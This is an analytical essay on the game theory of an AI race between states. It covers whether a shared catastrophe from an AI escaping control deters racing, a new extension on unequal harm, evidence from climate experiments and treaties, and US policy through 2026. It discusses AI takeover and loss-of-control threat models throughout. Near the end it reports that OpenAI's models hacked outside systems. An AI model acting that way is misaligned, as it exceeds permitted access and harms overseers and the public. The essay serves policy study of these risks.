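In Safe Harmony, a state pauses even against a rival that races if catastrophe is bad enough, because pausing slightly reduces the chance of catastrophe. When two evenly matched states both race, that chance is 15%. If one of them pauses, it still has an 18% chance of winning, and its AI would be safe, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12%. This cannot happen in Tan's model, where a state that waits is certain to come second and the rival's AI is just as dangerous as its own would have been, so waiting doesn't reduce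 the danger.

The cancellation therefore depends on the assumptions that the rival will deploy and that holding back won't make a disaster less likely. The second assumption is doubtful in a long research race, where a careful state may still finish first. It is more plausible in the last days before deployment, if both states have a system ready.

Roussel and colleagues find that pausing becomes easier when the winner gains less over the loser, and when nobody is sure what it would take to build superintelligence. For two level states, doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less.

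They also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023. This is weak evidence about C. A government can fund a safety institute and still believe that losing the race would be worse than the risk of catastrophe, and its citizens can fear extinction without much affecting its strategy.

### Accidents and the belief in being safer

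Tan predicts that a warning shot would do little to slow the race. A limited disaster might convince both states that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect the choice between first and second. In Tan's view, only an accident severe enough to change the payoffs would help, for instance by leading governments to penalise unsafe deployment or share the prize.

In the worked example, suppose an accident raises both states' estimate of D from 100 to 1,000. A state that is certain its rival will deploy still gains 70 by being first, as Tan says. For a state that expects its rival to hold back, the payoff from deploying falls from +50 to −130. Before the accident, a pause would have been unstable even if the states trusted each other, because both wanted to deploy. After it, a pause could last if each state trusted the other to hold back, but the accident does not create that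 trust.

An accident could also change beliefs about π, the chance that an AI stays under control, and therefore the advantage of being first, which is πV − I. The effect is modest unless the accident lowers estimates of π a great deal. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, being first would still be worth 30 more than being second, and the advantage would disappear only at π = 0.1.

The shared loss can even speed up a race if each state believes that it is the safer developer. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of staying under control but its rival's has only a 70% chance. The advantage of being first then includes an extra term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium":

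D × (own π − rival's π)

With D = 1,000 this adds 100 to the original 70. A bigger disaster makes it seem more urgent to deploy before the careless rival does. In the example, once D exceeds 100, such a state would prefer deploying to coming second even if the prize were worthless. A warning shot that raised D would then speed up the race.

Both states can hold this belief at once, although they can't both be right. Tan sees similar reasoning among the heads of leading AI companies, several of whom have justified building advanced AI partly on the grounds that their rivals are less committed to safety.

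Here too the conclusion depends on the rival going ahead. If the rival holds back, the state that believes it is safer still gets −130 from deploying and 0 from waiting. That belief raises the trust it needs from 21% to 40%, which makes an agreement harder to reach but not impossible.

Tan proposes two ways of changing the payoffs. One is to penalize only the state that deploys, so that the penalty no longer cancels out. In the original example, with a prize of 100, a penalty of 350 for an AI that escapes control would remove the advantage of being first. But no authority could collect such a sum from the United States or China. The other is to share the prize, as in the windfall pledge. The advantage of being first would disappear if the second state received about 44% of the prize. States could agree to this between themselves, though the loser would have to trust an all-powerful winner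 to pay.

### Cooperation over time

Real governments can slow down, watch what the rival does and speed up again, rather than choosing once and for all. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

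Each firm chooses between racing at top speed and "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety allows. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, the firms race, and permanent pacing can't last from a level start.
- If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If it is high, pacing is stable and perpetual racing is not.

The boundaries come from comparing the danger with what a firm gains by going faster. At the lower boundary, the two firms do equally well whether both race or both pace. Above the upper boundary, a firm that is slightly ahead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slowed. The more advanced firm determines the danger for everyone, so its restraint makes both firms safer. As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the shared loss doesn't cancel out when holding back reduces the risk.

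In the intermediate case, a threat can sustain cooperation. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either breaks away, both race forever. A firm considering breaking away must weigh a temporary lead against permanent racing and the greater danger that comes with it. For firms with equal prospects, the threat works whenever both would be better off pacing forever than racing forever, provided the danger is capped low enough to make the threat of racing credible. The danger of mutual racing, which seems to trap both firms when the game is played once, therefore gives them a reason to keep pacing when it is repeated.

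Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation. If a firm can hide its progress for a year, it can race for a year before its rival reacts, and the resulting lead will last. At intermediate levels of danger, firms keep cooperating only if this delay in reacting is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten it.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models make different assumptions. In the earlier model, teams make a single choice, and learning that the race is close tempts them to take risks. In the later one, firms learn whether a rival is cheating and have time to respond.

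Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms, and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The biggest difference between the two cases is that no firm in the model ever wins outright. A lead brings higher profits, but the other firm can still retaliate. If a state expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage within weeks of breaking an agreement, its rival's threat to race forever would do little to deter it.

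Abraham and colleagues also find that restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far away. In their repeated game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each country earns something from ordinary AI progress. In the earlier example, accelerating is worth 24 and the shared cost is 14. If each country sticks to one strategy and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least 1.1 more per round by going slowly than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 10 more.

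Tan expects reliable monitoring to have a similar weakness. While both states are years from AGI, inspections can reassure each of them that it has time to work on safety. Once AGI is close, the same inspections might show the trailing state that it is about to lose everything, and it might then deploy an unsafe system of its own.

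## What changes if one side expects to suffer less?

Unequal harm can slow a race or speed it up, depending on whose accident a government fears more. A government that would suffer most from its own AI disaster has a reason to be careful whatever its rival does, but little reason to stop a careless rival. A government that fears its rival's disaster more than its own has a stronger reason to deploy first. If one state would suffer less no matter who causes the disaster, a promise of mutual restraint may not be enough to persuade it, and the more exposed state may have to offer it something more to get a deal.

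### Splitting the loss in two

A shared loss cancels out in Tan's model because both states lose the same amount, D, whoever deployed the AI that escaped control. Tan leaves unequal losses to future research. The extension below is new here and does not come from Tan's paper. It splits D into two numbers:

- A is what a state loses if the AI it deployed itself escapes control.
- B is what the same state loses if the AI its rival deployed escapes control.

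The expected payoffs become:

First = πV − (1 − π)A − I

Second = −(1 − π)B

As before, V is the prize, I is the cost of deploying and π is the chance that the AI does what its developer intends. A state would rather be first than second if the prize is larger than:

(I + (1 − π)(A − B)) / π

If A and B are equal, the threshold is the same as Tan's. If A is larger, the difference works like a fine that only the deploying state pays, except that no authority has to impose it. Tan's formula for such a fine has the same form.

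The table uses the earlier values of V = 100, I = 10 and π = 0.8. With these values, a state would rather be second if A exceeds B by more than 350.

| Situation | Both hold back | Deploy while the rival holds back | Hold back while the rival deploys | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own accident is worse (A = 1,000, B = 100) | 0 | −130 | −20 | −75 |
| Rival's accident is worse (A = 100, B = 1,000) | 0 | +50 | −200 | −75 |
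| Sheltered state (A = B = 100) | 0 | +50 | −20 | +15 |
| Exposed state (A = B = 1,000) | 0 | −130 | −200 | −165 |

#### Each state fears its own accident more

If A is 1,000 and B is 100 for both states, the threshold is 237.5, above the prize of 100. Each state then does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. If the rival also holds back, the state gets 0 instead of −130. If the rival deploys, the state gets −20 instead of −75 or −130. Each state would therefore restrain itself without trust, inspections or a treaty.

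The drawback is that neither state would do much about a reckless rival. If both states lost 1,000 in any disaster, a rival's deployment would give the other an expected loss of 200. Here the expected loss is only 20, so a government would accept a loss of at most 20 to prevent the deployment. Suppose the rival's leaders wrongly believe that their AI is almost certain to stay under control. The other government might see the mistake and still decide that correcting it was not worth a diplomatic crisis, or sharing safety research it would rather keep secret.

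This restraint also depends on the assumption that a rival's success does no harm. Roussel and colleagues use the term "safe loss" for when the rival wins but the player stays safe. A safe loss could still be very bad for a state dominated by its rival. If the damage from losing to a well-controlled AI exceeded about 138, each state would again rather be first than second. Each would keep to a mutual pause but would deploy if it expected the other to.

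#### Each state fears its rival's accident more

If A is 100 and B is 1,000, the threshold is −212.5. A negative threshold means that a state would rather deploy than come second even if the AI had negative value. Deploying is also worth 50 more than a mutual pause. Both states therefore race, and each expects to lose 75, although each would get 0 if both paused.

A government might expect to suffer less from a takeover by its own AI than by a foreign one for at least two reasons. It might think that it could shut down a system its own engineers had built but would be helpless against a foreign one. Or it might expect an AI trained for its armed forces to go on attacking the country's enemies after escaping control. Either belief is enough to drive a race, even if it is wrong.

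The effect resembles Tan's "saviour premium", but here the state only needs to think that its rival's AI would do more damage, not that it is more likely to escape.

#### One state is more exposed than the other

In the third case, one state loses 1,000 and the other loses 100, no matter who deploys. The exposed state might run its banks, hospitals and power grid on connected AI systems, while the sheltered state has kept manual controls and people who know how to use them.

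The sheltered state gains 50 by deploying if the exposed state holds back. The exposed state cannot deter it by threatening to race too, because the sheltered state still expects to gain 15 if both rush. Once the exposed state expects its rival to deploy, it does better by rushing (−165) than by waiting (−200), so the state with the most to lose from a disaster joins a race it would give something up to avoid.

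The exposed state could prevent this by compensating the sheltered state. It expects −130 if it deploys first, so it would offer up to 130 for a pause, and up to 200 if it had no chance of deploying first. The sheltered state needs at least 50 to give up deploying. Any compensation between 50 and 130 would therefore leave both better off than if either deployed first. It could be money, market access or a promised share of the benefits from a later, safer AI.

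Reciprocity alone would not produce this deal, because the sheltered state prefers deploying to a pause that both sides keep. Compensation also creates problems. The sheltered state has a reason to understate how much it would suffer, since this raises the payment it can demand. It could also take the payment and deploy a year later, so the exposed state would do better to pay in instalments. And the exposed state might worry that the sheltered state would spend the money on AI.

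### How speed and spread change the incentives

In a fast worldwide takeover, A and B are equal because a state loses everything no matter who deployed the AI. In a fast regional loss of control, A is larger than B, at least at first. The difference depends on whether the disaster spreads and how long that takes.

Suppose a disaster in the rival's country would do a state 100 units of harm if it stayed there and 1,000 if it spread worldwide, while a disaster at home would do 1,000 either way. The state would rather be second if it thought the chance of spreading was below about 61%, and first if it thought the chance was higher. So a government that did not believe anyone could contain an AI disaster abroad would have much the same incentives as one that expected a fast worldwide takeover.

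Delay matters because governments tend to give less weight to harm further in the future. In the next table, every disaster eventually causes each state harm of 1,000, and governments discount the future at 10% a year. The rows differ only in when the harm arrives.

| When the harm arrives | A, as counted today | B, as counted today | Smallest prize that makes a state want to be first |
|---|---|---|---|
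| Everywhere at once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 12.5 |
| At once for the developer state, five years later for its rival | 1,000 | 621 | 107 |
| At once for the developer state, ten years later for its rival | 1,000 | 386 | 166 |
| After ten years for the developer state, after sixteen for its rival | 386 | 218 | 54 |

With a prize of 100, a state in either of the two middle rows would rather be second. A delay of about five years before the rival's disaster harms it is enough to make it wait, even though the disaster would eventually harm it just as badly. At a discount rate of 5%, the delay would have to be about nine years.

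The last row uses the dates from the earlier example of gradual loss of control, in which one country lost control in year 10 and another in year 16. Harm is uneven here too, yet the state wants to be first. It enjoys ten good years before its own disaster, which is so far away that it counts for little in the state's decision, and the six-year gap counts for even less. Uneven harm therefore does little to slow a race unless the developer state suffers soon after it deploys.

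### When only the careless suffer

Several researchers have modelled races in which a disaster mainly harms the player who caused it. Their results suggest that this risk often fails to stop a race, because losing to a rival can be as bad as having an accident.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that either take precautions or skip them to move faster. In the main version, only teams that skip precautions can have a disaster, and it wipes out everything they have earned. Teams copy whichever others are doing well rather than working out the best strategy in advance, so successful behaviour spreads.

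Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, and that the race is short, so the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. If every team skips precautions and avoids disaster, they reach the prize sooner and earn 1.5 times as much per unit of time. They would all do better by being careful if the chance of disaster exceeded 33%. But with two teams, caution wins out only if that chance exceeds 78%, because a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads and leaves everyone worse off. With five teams, caution wins out only above 94%, because a single careless team can beat all the careful ones.

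Private risk is such a weak deterrent in this model partly because a disaster leaves a careless team with nothing, while a careful team that loses a short race gets almost nothing. In the first case above, the loss from a disaster is ten times the value of the prize, so states would be much more careful if they believed the estimate.

Han and colleagues also test what happens if a careless team's disaster destroys some or all of a careful rival's earnings. In a short race this makes little difference, since the careful team had little to lose. In a long race, careless behaviour becomes slightly more common. The extension gives the same result for the same reason, which is that holding back protects a state less as B rises towards A.

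#### Hostile rivals

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two states that learn more about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster.

Their main model represents enmity with the same number, e, as the model of Armstrong and colleagues, so losing is nearly as bad as a disaster when e is close to 1. A state that is far behind tends to give up, but one that is closer and very hostile to the leader may gamble on a technology it doesn't fully understand. If such a state caught up, it might become more careful, because it could then compete with a safer version. More enmity never makes a disaster less likely in the model.

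Stafford and colleagues also consider "private risks", where an accident mainly harms the state that deployed the technology. Their main results still hold, because the winner still harms the loser. However, a state no longer has a reason to deploy early just to stop its rival from causing a disaster that would hit both.

Aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the American military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets. This was a private risk, because the losses fell on the country taking it, and the United States carried on because losing the war would have been worse. A government that saw AI as a similar contest might accept a great deal of harm at home.

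#### Protection can encourage risk

According to Stafford and colleagues, making a technology safer can increase the danger, because states may respond by using a more powerful version. In one of their worked examples, where e is 0.3, both states always use the most powerful version if each attempt with it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, they can settle into a pattern in which neither state uses it.

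Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm then gives up less by staying within the safe level. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, such progress makes a dangerous option more tempting. Whether safety research helps could therefore depend on whether it speeds up careful development or makes developers less afraid of reckless development.

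Similarly, a state's efforts to protect itself can weaken the case for cooperation. Suppose an exposed state builds offline backups for its hospitals, banks and power stations, which cuts its losses from any AI disaster from 1,000 to 100. Deploying while its rival holds back would then be worth +50 instead of −130, so a state that would have kept a mutual pause would now break it. If it instead only learned to disconnect from foreign networks, B would fall but A would not. The state would then have less reason to deploy, and less reason to care whether its rival did. Backups and emergency plans are still worth having because they would save lives in a disaster.

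### Accepting a loss because a rival loses more

So far, each state has cared only about its own losses. Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether states also care about relative gains, meaning how well they do compared with others. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that they do, because today's partner could be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed this in a formula that, in words, is:

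Satisfaction = own result − k × (rival's result − own result)

The number k measures how much a state minds falling behind. At k = 0, it cares only about its own result.

The formula also works for losses. Suppose an AI disaster costs a state 100 and its rival 1,000. The state's satisfaction is −100 + 900k, which is positive if k is above about 0.11, so even a state that cared only slightly about its relative position would count the disaster as a gain. If the rival lost only 200, k would have to be above 1. If both lost the same amount, the state would be worse off whatever k was, because its relative position would not change.

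If each state fears its own accident more than its rival's, a state that deploys causes an expected harm of 130 to itself and 20 to its rival. A state with k above 0.18 would prefer its rival's deployment to a pause on both sides, so it would hold back and hope its rival went ahead. It would also have a reason to conceal any safety problem it found in its rival's AI.

#### When do relative gains matter?

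Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains matters much less when there are more than two states. A state that weakens itself to weaken one rival also falls behind everyone else. Suppose we add five other powers that lose nothing to the example of the 100 and 1,000 losses, and the state cares equally about its position relative to all six. The average loss among the six is 167, only 67 more than the state's own. The state would welcome the disaster only if k were above 1.5, compared with 0.11 with a single rival.

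By Snidal's argument, relative gains could matter a lot in a contest between the United States and China, provided each government pays little attention to anyone else. But India, Japan and the European Union would remain after a disaster that crippled one of the two and damaged the other.

Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, gave a different account of when relative gains matter. In his model, states care only about their own welfare, but a state that gains more now may be able to attack later. Each state has to worry about the gap between them if war would do the stronger side little harm, but the gap is much less dangerous and cooperation is easier if war would be very harmful.

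Nuclear weapons make war between great powers extremely destructive, so by Powell's argument these powers could probably tolerate one gaining somewhat more than another. AI might change that. A state that expected advanced AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage would also expect to suffer little if it used force, so even a small lead would seem worth having.

An AI disaster abroad may be a poor way to get such a lead, though. A rival that has lost control of its AI may still have nuclear weapons. Grieco's formula is also misleading for very large losses, because it implies that a big enough gap could make up for any loss. States worry about their relative position mainly because they want to survive, so accepting a loss that threatened their survival would make little sense. A government is most likely to accept a loss in return for a larger one abroad if it expects to recover, cares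 mainly about one rival, and believes it could use its lead before others caught up.

### Experiments with unequal stakes

The closest laboratory evidence on whether governments would risk an AI disaster comes from games about climate change, in which students contribute money to prevent a shared loss. No experiment has had real governments make this decision.

Manfred Milinski and others introduced the standard game in 2008. Each member of a group of six started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability the experimenters had announced in advance. Five of ten groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*,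 which repeated the game at 90%, also stresses that only about half of the original groups succeeded.

The failures at 10% were reasonable, because a player who paid a fair share of €20 would end with €20, while one who paid nothing could expect €36. At 90%, a player who paid nothing could expect only €4, but half the groups still failed. A large shared danger made cooperation more likely but did not guarantee it, even when everyone knew the danger and the target exactly.

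#### Unequal wealth

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested a version with 240 students and a 50% chance of loss. In half of the groups, a computer made three players contribute €4 in each of the first three rounds and the other three contribute nothing. When the players could start choosing their contributions, the "rich" had €40 left and the "poor" had €28. Some groups could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they planned to give.

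| | Equal wealth | Unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The samples are so small that, if inequality made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between five successes and two would arise by chance about one time in six. What the groups contributed is more informative. In successful groups with unequal wealth, the rich gave more in the later rounds, until the rich and the poor had contributed about €20 each. In failing groups, the rich had given an average of €12.83 by the end and the poor €18.17.

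The rich players' early contributions were a good guide to the outcome: in the first round with a free choice, they averaged €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Predictably, more of the poor (90%) than of the rich (62%) thought that the rich should contribute more. An exposed state and a sheltered one would probably disagree in much the same way about who should give up more for a pause.

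#### Unequal risk

Unequal risk is closer than unequal wealth to the question of who would suffer less in an AI disaster. When experimenters combined the two in 2013, so that poorer players also faced greater risk, cooperation collapsed. The rich contributed a smaller share of their money when they were less at risk. Players who doubted the danger of real climate change also contributed less, although the experimenters told everyone what was at stake in the game.

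The sheltered state in the extension behaves like these rich players. The experiment also suggests that people may act on such a difference even when doing so ruins everyone's chances. The richer players could also have prevented the loss most easily. A powerful state that thought itself well protected against a rogue AI could be in a similar position.

#### An uncertain threshold

Players in Milinski's game knew how much they had to contribute, but governments do not know which AI system would be the first that nobody could control. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty on 400 students in groups of ten. The students bought chips to avert a loss, and the experimenters never told them that the game was about climate.

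When everyone knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, groups avoided it in 18 of 20 games. Whether the loss was exactly €15 each or somewhere between €10 and €20 made no significant difference. But when the required number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the loss was certain in 16 of 20 games and at least 80% likely in the other four.

When the threshold was uncertain, each chip after the first hundred made the loss one percentage point less likely, which was worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also earned each player €0.05. A chip that cost €1 therefore returned €2 to the whole group but only €0.20 to its buyer. When the threshold was known, one missing chip could cause the loss, so each player had a strong reason to do what the others expected.

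Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when they did not know the threshold. About four in five contributed less than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those who knew the threshold contributed at least as much as they had pledged. Both failures with a known threshold happened because one person contributed far less than they had pledged.

For AI, these results suggest that governments could cooperate without agreeing on exactly how bad a disaster would be, as long as they agreed it would be bad enough. Disagreement about which systems are dangerous would be a bigger obstacle. A government could always argue that one more model was still safe, and a sheltered government would lose less if it was wrong.

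### Vulnerable states and environmental treaties

Treaties offer evidence about real governments. In a 1994 study, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta asked why some states press for environmental agreements and others resist them. They compared how vulnerable each state was to the pollution with how much it would cost to reduce it, which gave four types:

| | Low cost of cutting pollution | High cost of cutting pollution |
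|---|---|---|
| **High vulnerability** | Pusher: presses for a strong treaty | Intermediate: wants a treaty but worries about the cost |
| **Low vulnerability** | Bystander: has little interest either way | Dragger: resists |

They applied this scheme to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain. The two factors explained much of how states behaved. Acid rain is an especially clear case of unequal harm, since the wind carries sulphur from some countries to others. Norway and Sweden, where acid rain was killing lake fish, wanted strict limits. Britain, whose sulphur often blew across the North Sea, did not sign the Helsinki Protocol.

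In this scheme, a state that expected to suffer little from an AI disaster and gain a lot from advanced AI would be a dragger. A state that expected to suffer greatly but also gain a lot would be an intermediate, and its position would be hard to predict.

#### Paying the other side

Exposed states have sometimes paid for cooperation. In 1976, the Netherlands, which was downstream and suffered much of the damage, agreed to pay 34% of the cost of keeping salt from French potash mines out of the Rhine. This closely resembles the deal between the exposed state and the sheltered one. Local opposition in France delayed ratification, and the agreement did not come into force until 1985.

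In 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol created a fund to help poorer countries replace the chemicals it restricted. China and India had both asked for such help, and they joined in 1991 and 1992. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. If a state loses more from the trade restrictions than it gains by staying out, it has a reason to join even if it doesn't feel threatened by the harm.

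Powerful countries may also make their own deal first to draw others in. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that many people saw a joint announcement on emissions by the United States and China this way. An agreement on AI may be easier to start between two states than among two hundred, but with only two members, each has an effective veto.

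### How far the evidence applies to AI

If one student in these games gave too little, another could give more and still save the group. Nobody can compensate for a rival that deploys an uncontrollable AI, so an agreement on dangerous AI needs every capable state to comply. A single state that expects to suffer less therefore matters more than a single student who gives too little.

A free rider in the laboratory also gains only a few euros and no power over the other players. Advanced AI might bring a government great wealth or military power, so the temptation to break an agreement could be far stronger than in the experiments. The danger would be far greater too, and it is unclear which difference matters more. Tavoni and colleagues warn against extrapolating too freely even to climate change, which the game was meant to represent.

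Governments also act on behalf of other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), representatives played for groups that could re-elect them or vote them out. People chose representatives who extorted cooperation by giving too little and leaving the other side to make up the difference. A sheltered state would be well placed to use this tactic, but with AI it could backfire badly, because an exposed state that refused to give in might decide to race.

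The treaty evidence has the advantage of involving real governments, but pollution is much easier to observe than the risk of losing control of an AI. Scientists can measure acid in a lake and trace much of it to particular countries, but no one can measure A and B for an AI disaster that has never happened. Governments will have to rely on theory, their own experts and perhaps wishful thinking, and each might convince itself that its networks are better protected.

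Vulnerability to AI could also change much faster than vulnerability to pollution. A country can't change which way the wind carries pollution, but within a few years it could hand over its power grid to AI systems or build backups for them. An agreement that suited both sides when they signed it could soon leave one of them paying too much or taking too large a risk.

The evidence is more useful for judging the direction of the effects than their size. States and students both tend to do less to prevent a harm that falls mainly on others, and both sometimes cooperate when the side with more to lose offers something in return. States can also change their minds about how exposed they are. West Germany resisted strict international limits on sulphur until the early 1980s, when reports of dying forests at home alarmed the public. It then became a leading supporter of the limits. An AI accident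 abroad might similarly change the mind of a government that had considered itself safe, if investigators traced the accident to a weakness that the government's own systems shared.

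## Which scenario does the United States plan for?

In its public documents, the US government plans for a race with China and treats loss of control mainly as a problem of cybersecurity and company safety. It does not appear to have published a view on whether an AI that escaped control would harm every country or mainly the one that built it. Some American company leaders and members of Congress take the danger of a catastrophe for everyone seriously and have proposed ways to slow down. Officials' private expectations are harder to determine, because a plan to win the race could come from people who think an AI takeover is impossible, people who fear one but fear China more, or people who have never thought about it.

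### Three doctrines

Amadori, Miotti and colleagues (2026) sort expert opinion on advanced AI into three doctrines. Andrea Miotti works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, so the classification comes from people who favour one of the doctrines. It is still useful for sorting American views, because each doctrine implies a different distribution of harm.

| Doctrine | Prediction | Who loses most |
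|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI can cheaply overcome its opponents' defences. | The losers of the race |
| Extinction | Humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence, and will die out or permanently lose its power. | Everyone, including the winner of the race |
| Replacement | AI takes over a large share of human tasks but does not fundamentally reshape civilisation. | Workers who lose their jobs and companies that fall behind, in states that still function |

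A government that believes only the dominance doctrine has strong reason to hurry, because it sees the danger in coming second. If it believes the extinction doctrine, winning the race would not protect it. Under the replacement doctrine, rivals compete for markets, and the hardest questions are about jobs and taxes at home.

None of the three doctrines covers a regional loss of control, in which an AI captures one country and leaves the rest alone. Harm is uneven under the dominance doctrine, but people in the winning state are still in charge, while under the extinction doctrine AI takes control from everyone.

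The doctrines also don't exclude one another. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He did not dismiss the possibility of losing control, but he was more worried about losing to China. In the game-theory models, this is the position of a state that expects its rival to deploy AI regardless of what the state itself does.

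### What the government has published

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In its opening statement, Trump calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged" global technological dominance a national security imperative.

In the plan, "dominance" has a milder meaning than in the dominance doctrine. The plan's main argument is that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain economically and militarily. Most of its proposals therefore concern data centres, electricity, chips and exports. A country could achieve all of this without being able to disarm any other country. Some parts of the plan, such as its proposals to retrain workers and study AI's effect on jobs, are closer to the replacement doctrine.

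The plan acknowledges that developers poorly understand how their most advanced systems work. It proposes a research programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, on interpreting and controlling these systems, because unpredictable ones are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It also calls for tests of whether models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and for checks on Chinese models for hidden weaknesses. These measures all address people using AI to do harm or AI being unreliable for its users. The plan contains no scenario in which an AI takes power, so it doesn't cover which countries such an AI would reach.

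#### The confidential framework

In 2026 the government paid more attention to the most advanced models. Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals largely with cybersecurity. It sets a policy of working with companies to strengthen government and private computer systems and to protect American technology from theft. It gives officials 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems.

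These measures would help against a Chinese hacker, a criminal or an escaped AI, so they are consistent with all three doctrines.

A voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems (the most capable ones) supports the order. The framework would be the natural place for the government to set out what it fears from these systems, but the government kept it confidential. In a letter of 9 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies urged Trump to release it (ARI, 2026). The framework might include a detailed test for loss of control, or no such test.

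#### The order and Accord of 29 September

Trump signed another executive order on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). As Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) explains, the order only tells the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". It defines the new term by the existing legal definition of AI, so it does not show an official belief that superintelligence has arrived, although its title suggests one. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to write into law.

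The official vocabulary therefore does little to show what the government expects. On a website called *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government says the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. The term could mean a machine that far exceeds every human, but under the order's definition it means AI in general, including chatbots. Using one name for both could also make it harder to write rules that apply only to systems that people might be unable to stop.

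On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a deliberately light, one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". The companies accept four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. A vague reference to future laws or regulations leaves room for stricter rules.

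The Accord comes closer to addressing loss of control than the Action Plan does. It followed what Basu considers the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems. The agreed standards include protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

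These measures all apply to what an American company does with its own systems. They could prevent an accident in the United States, which would protect other countries too, but they do nothing about an accident in China. They also don't establish who would warn foreign governments if an American system escaped.

#### Abroad

American diplomats have mostly tried to move the discussion away from safety. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, who heads the White House's science office, praised the opportunities AI offers and recalled that Vance had tried to shift the discussion "from safety to opportunity" a year earlier. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarises his message as rejecting global governance in favour of national "AI sovereignty", to be achieved with American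 technology.

The government wants allies to buy the whole American "stack", from chips to models. This policy could affect how far a loss of control spreads, though nothing suggests that officials chose it for that reason. If ministries in 20 countries ran on the same few American models, a flaw in one model could affect all of those ministries, and an accident in the United States would harm its allies more than it otherwise would. Allies that ran the models on their own computers might be able to disconnect from American networks, but they would still have the flawed model.

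#### What Trump has said

Trump has occasionally sounded more cautious than the documents. After he met Xi Jinping in November 2026, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". In remarks on 4 December about why he prefers the new name, he said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little caution (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

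The second remark shows at least that Trump has heard the idea that AI could become too powerful. He made the remark in passing while defending a choice of words, and he didn't say what he thinks would follow, who would be in danger, or how quickly.

### How much can we infer from this?

The documents show that the government wants to stay ahead of China, that it worries about cyberattacks and theft, and that by late 2026 it wanted companies to check their own systems. They do not establish that the government has ruled out a takeover. Governments often keep their plans for extreme emergencies secret, and they may not discuss a danger publicly for fear of causing alarm or discouraging investment.

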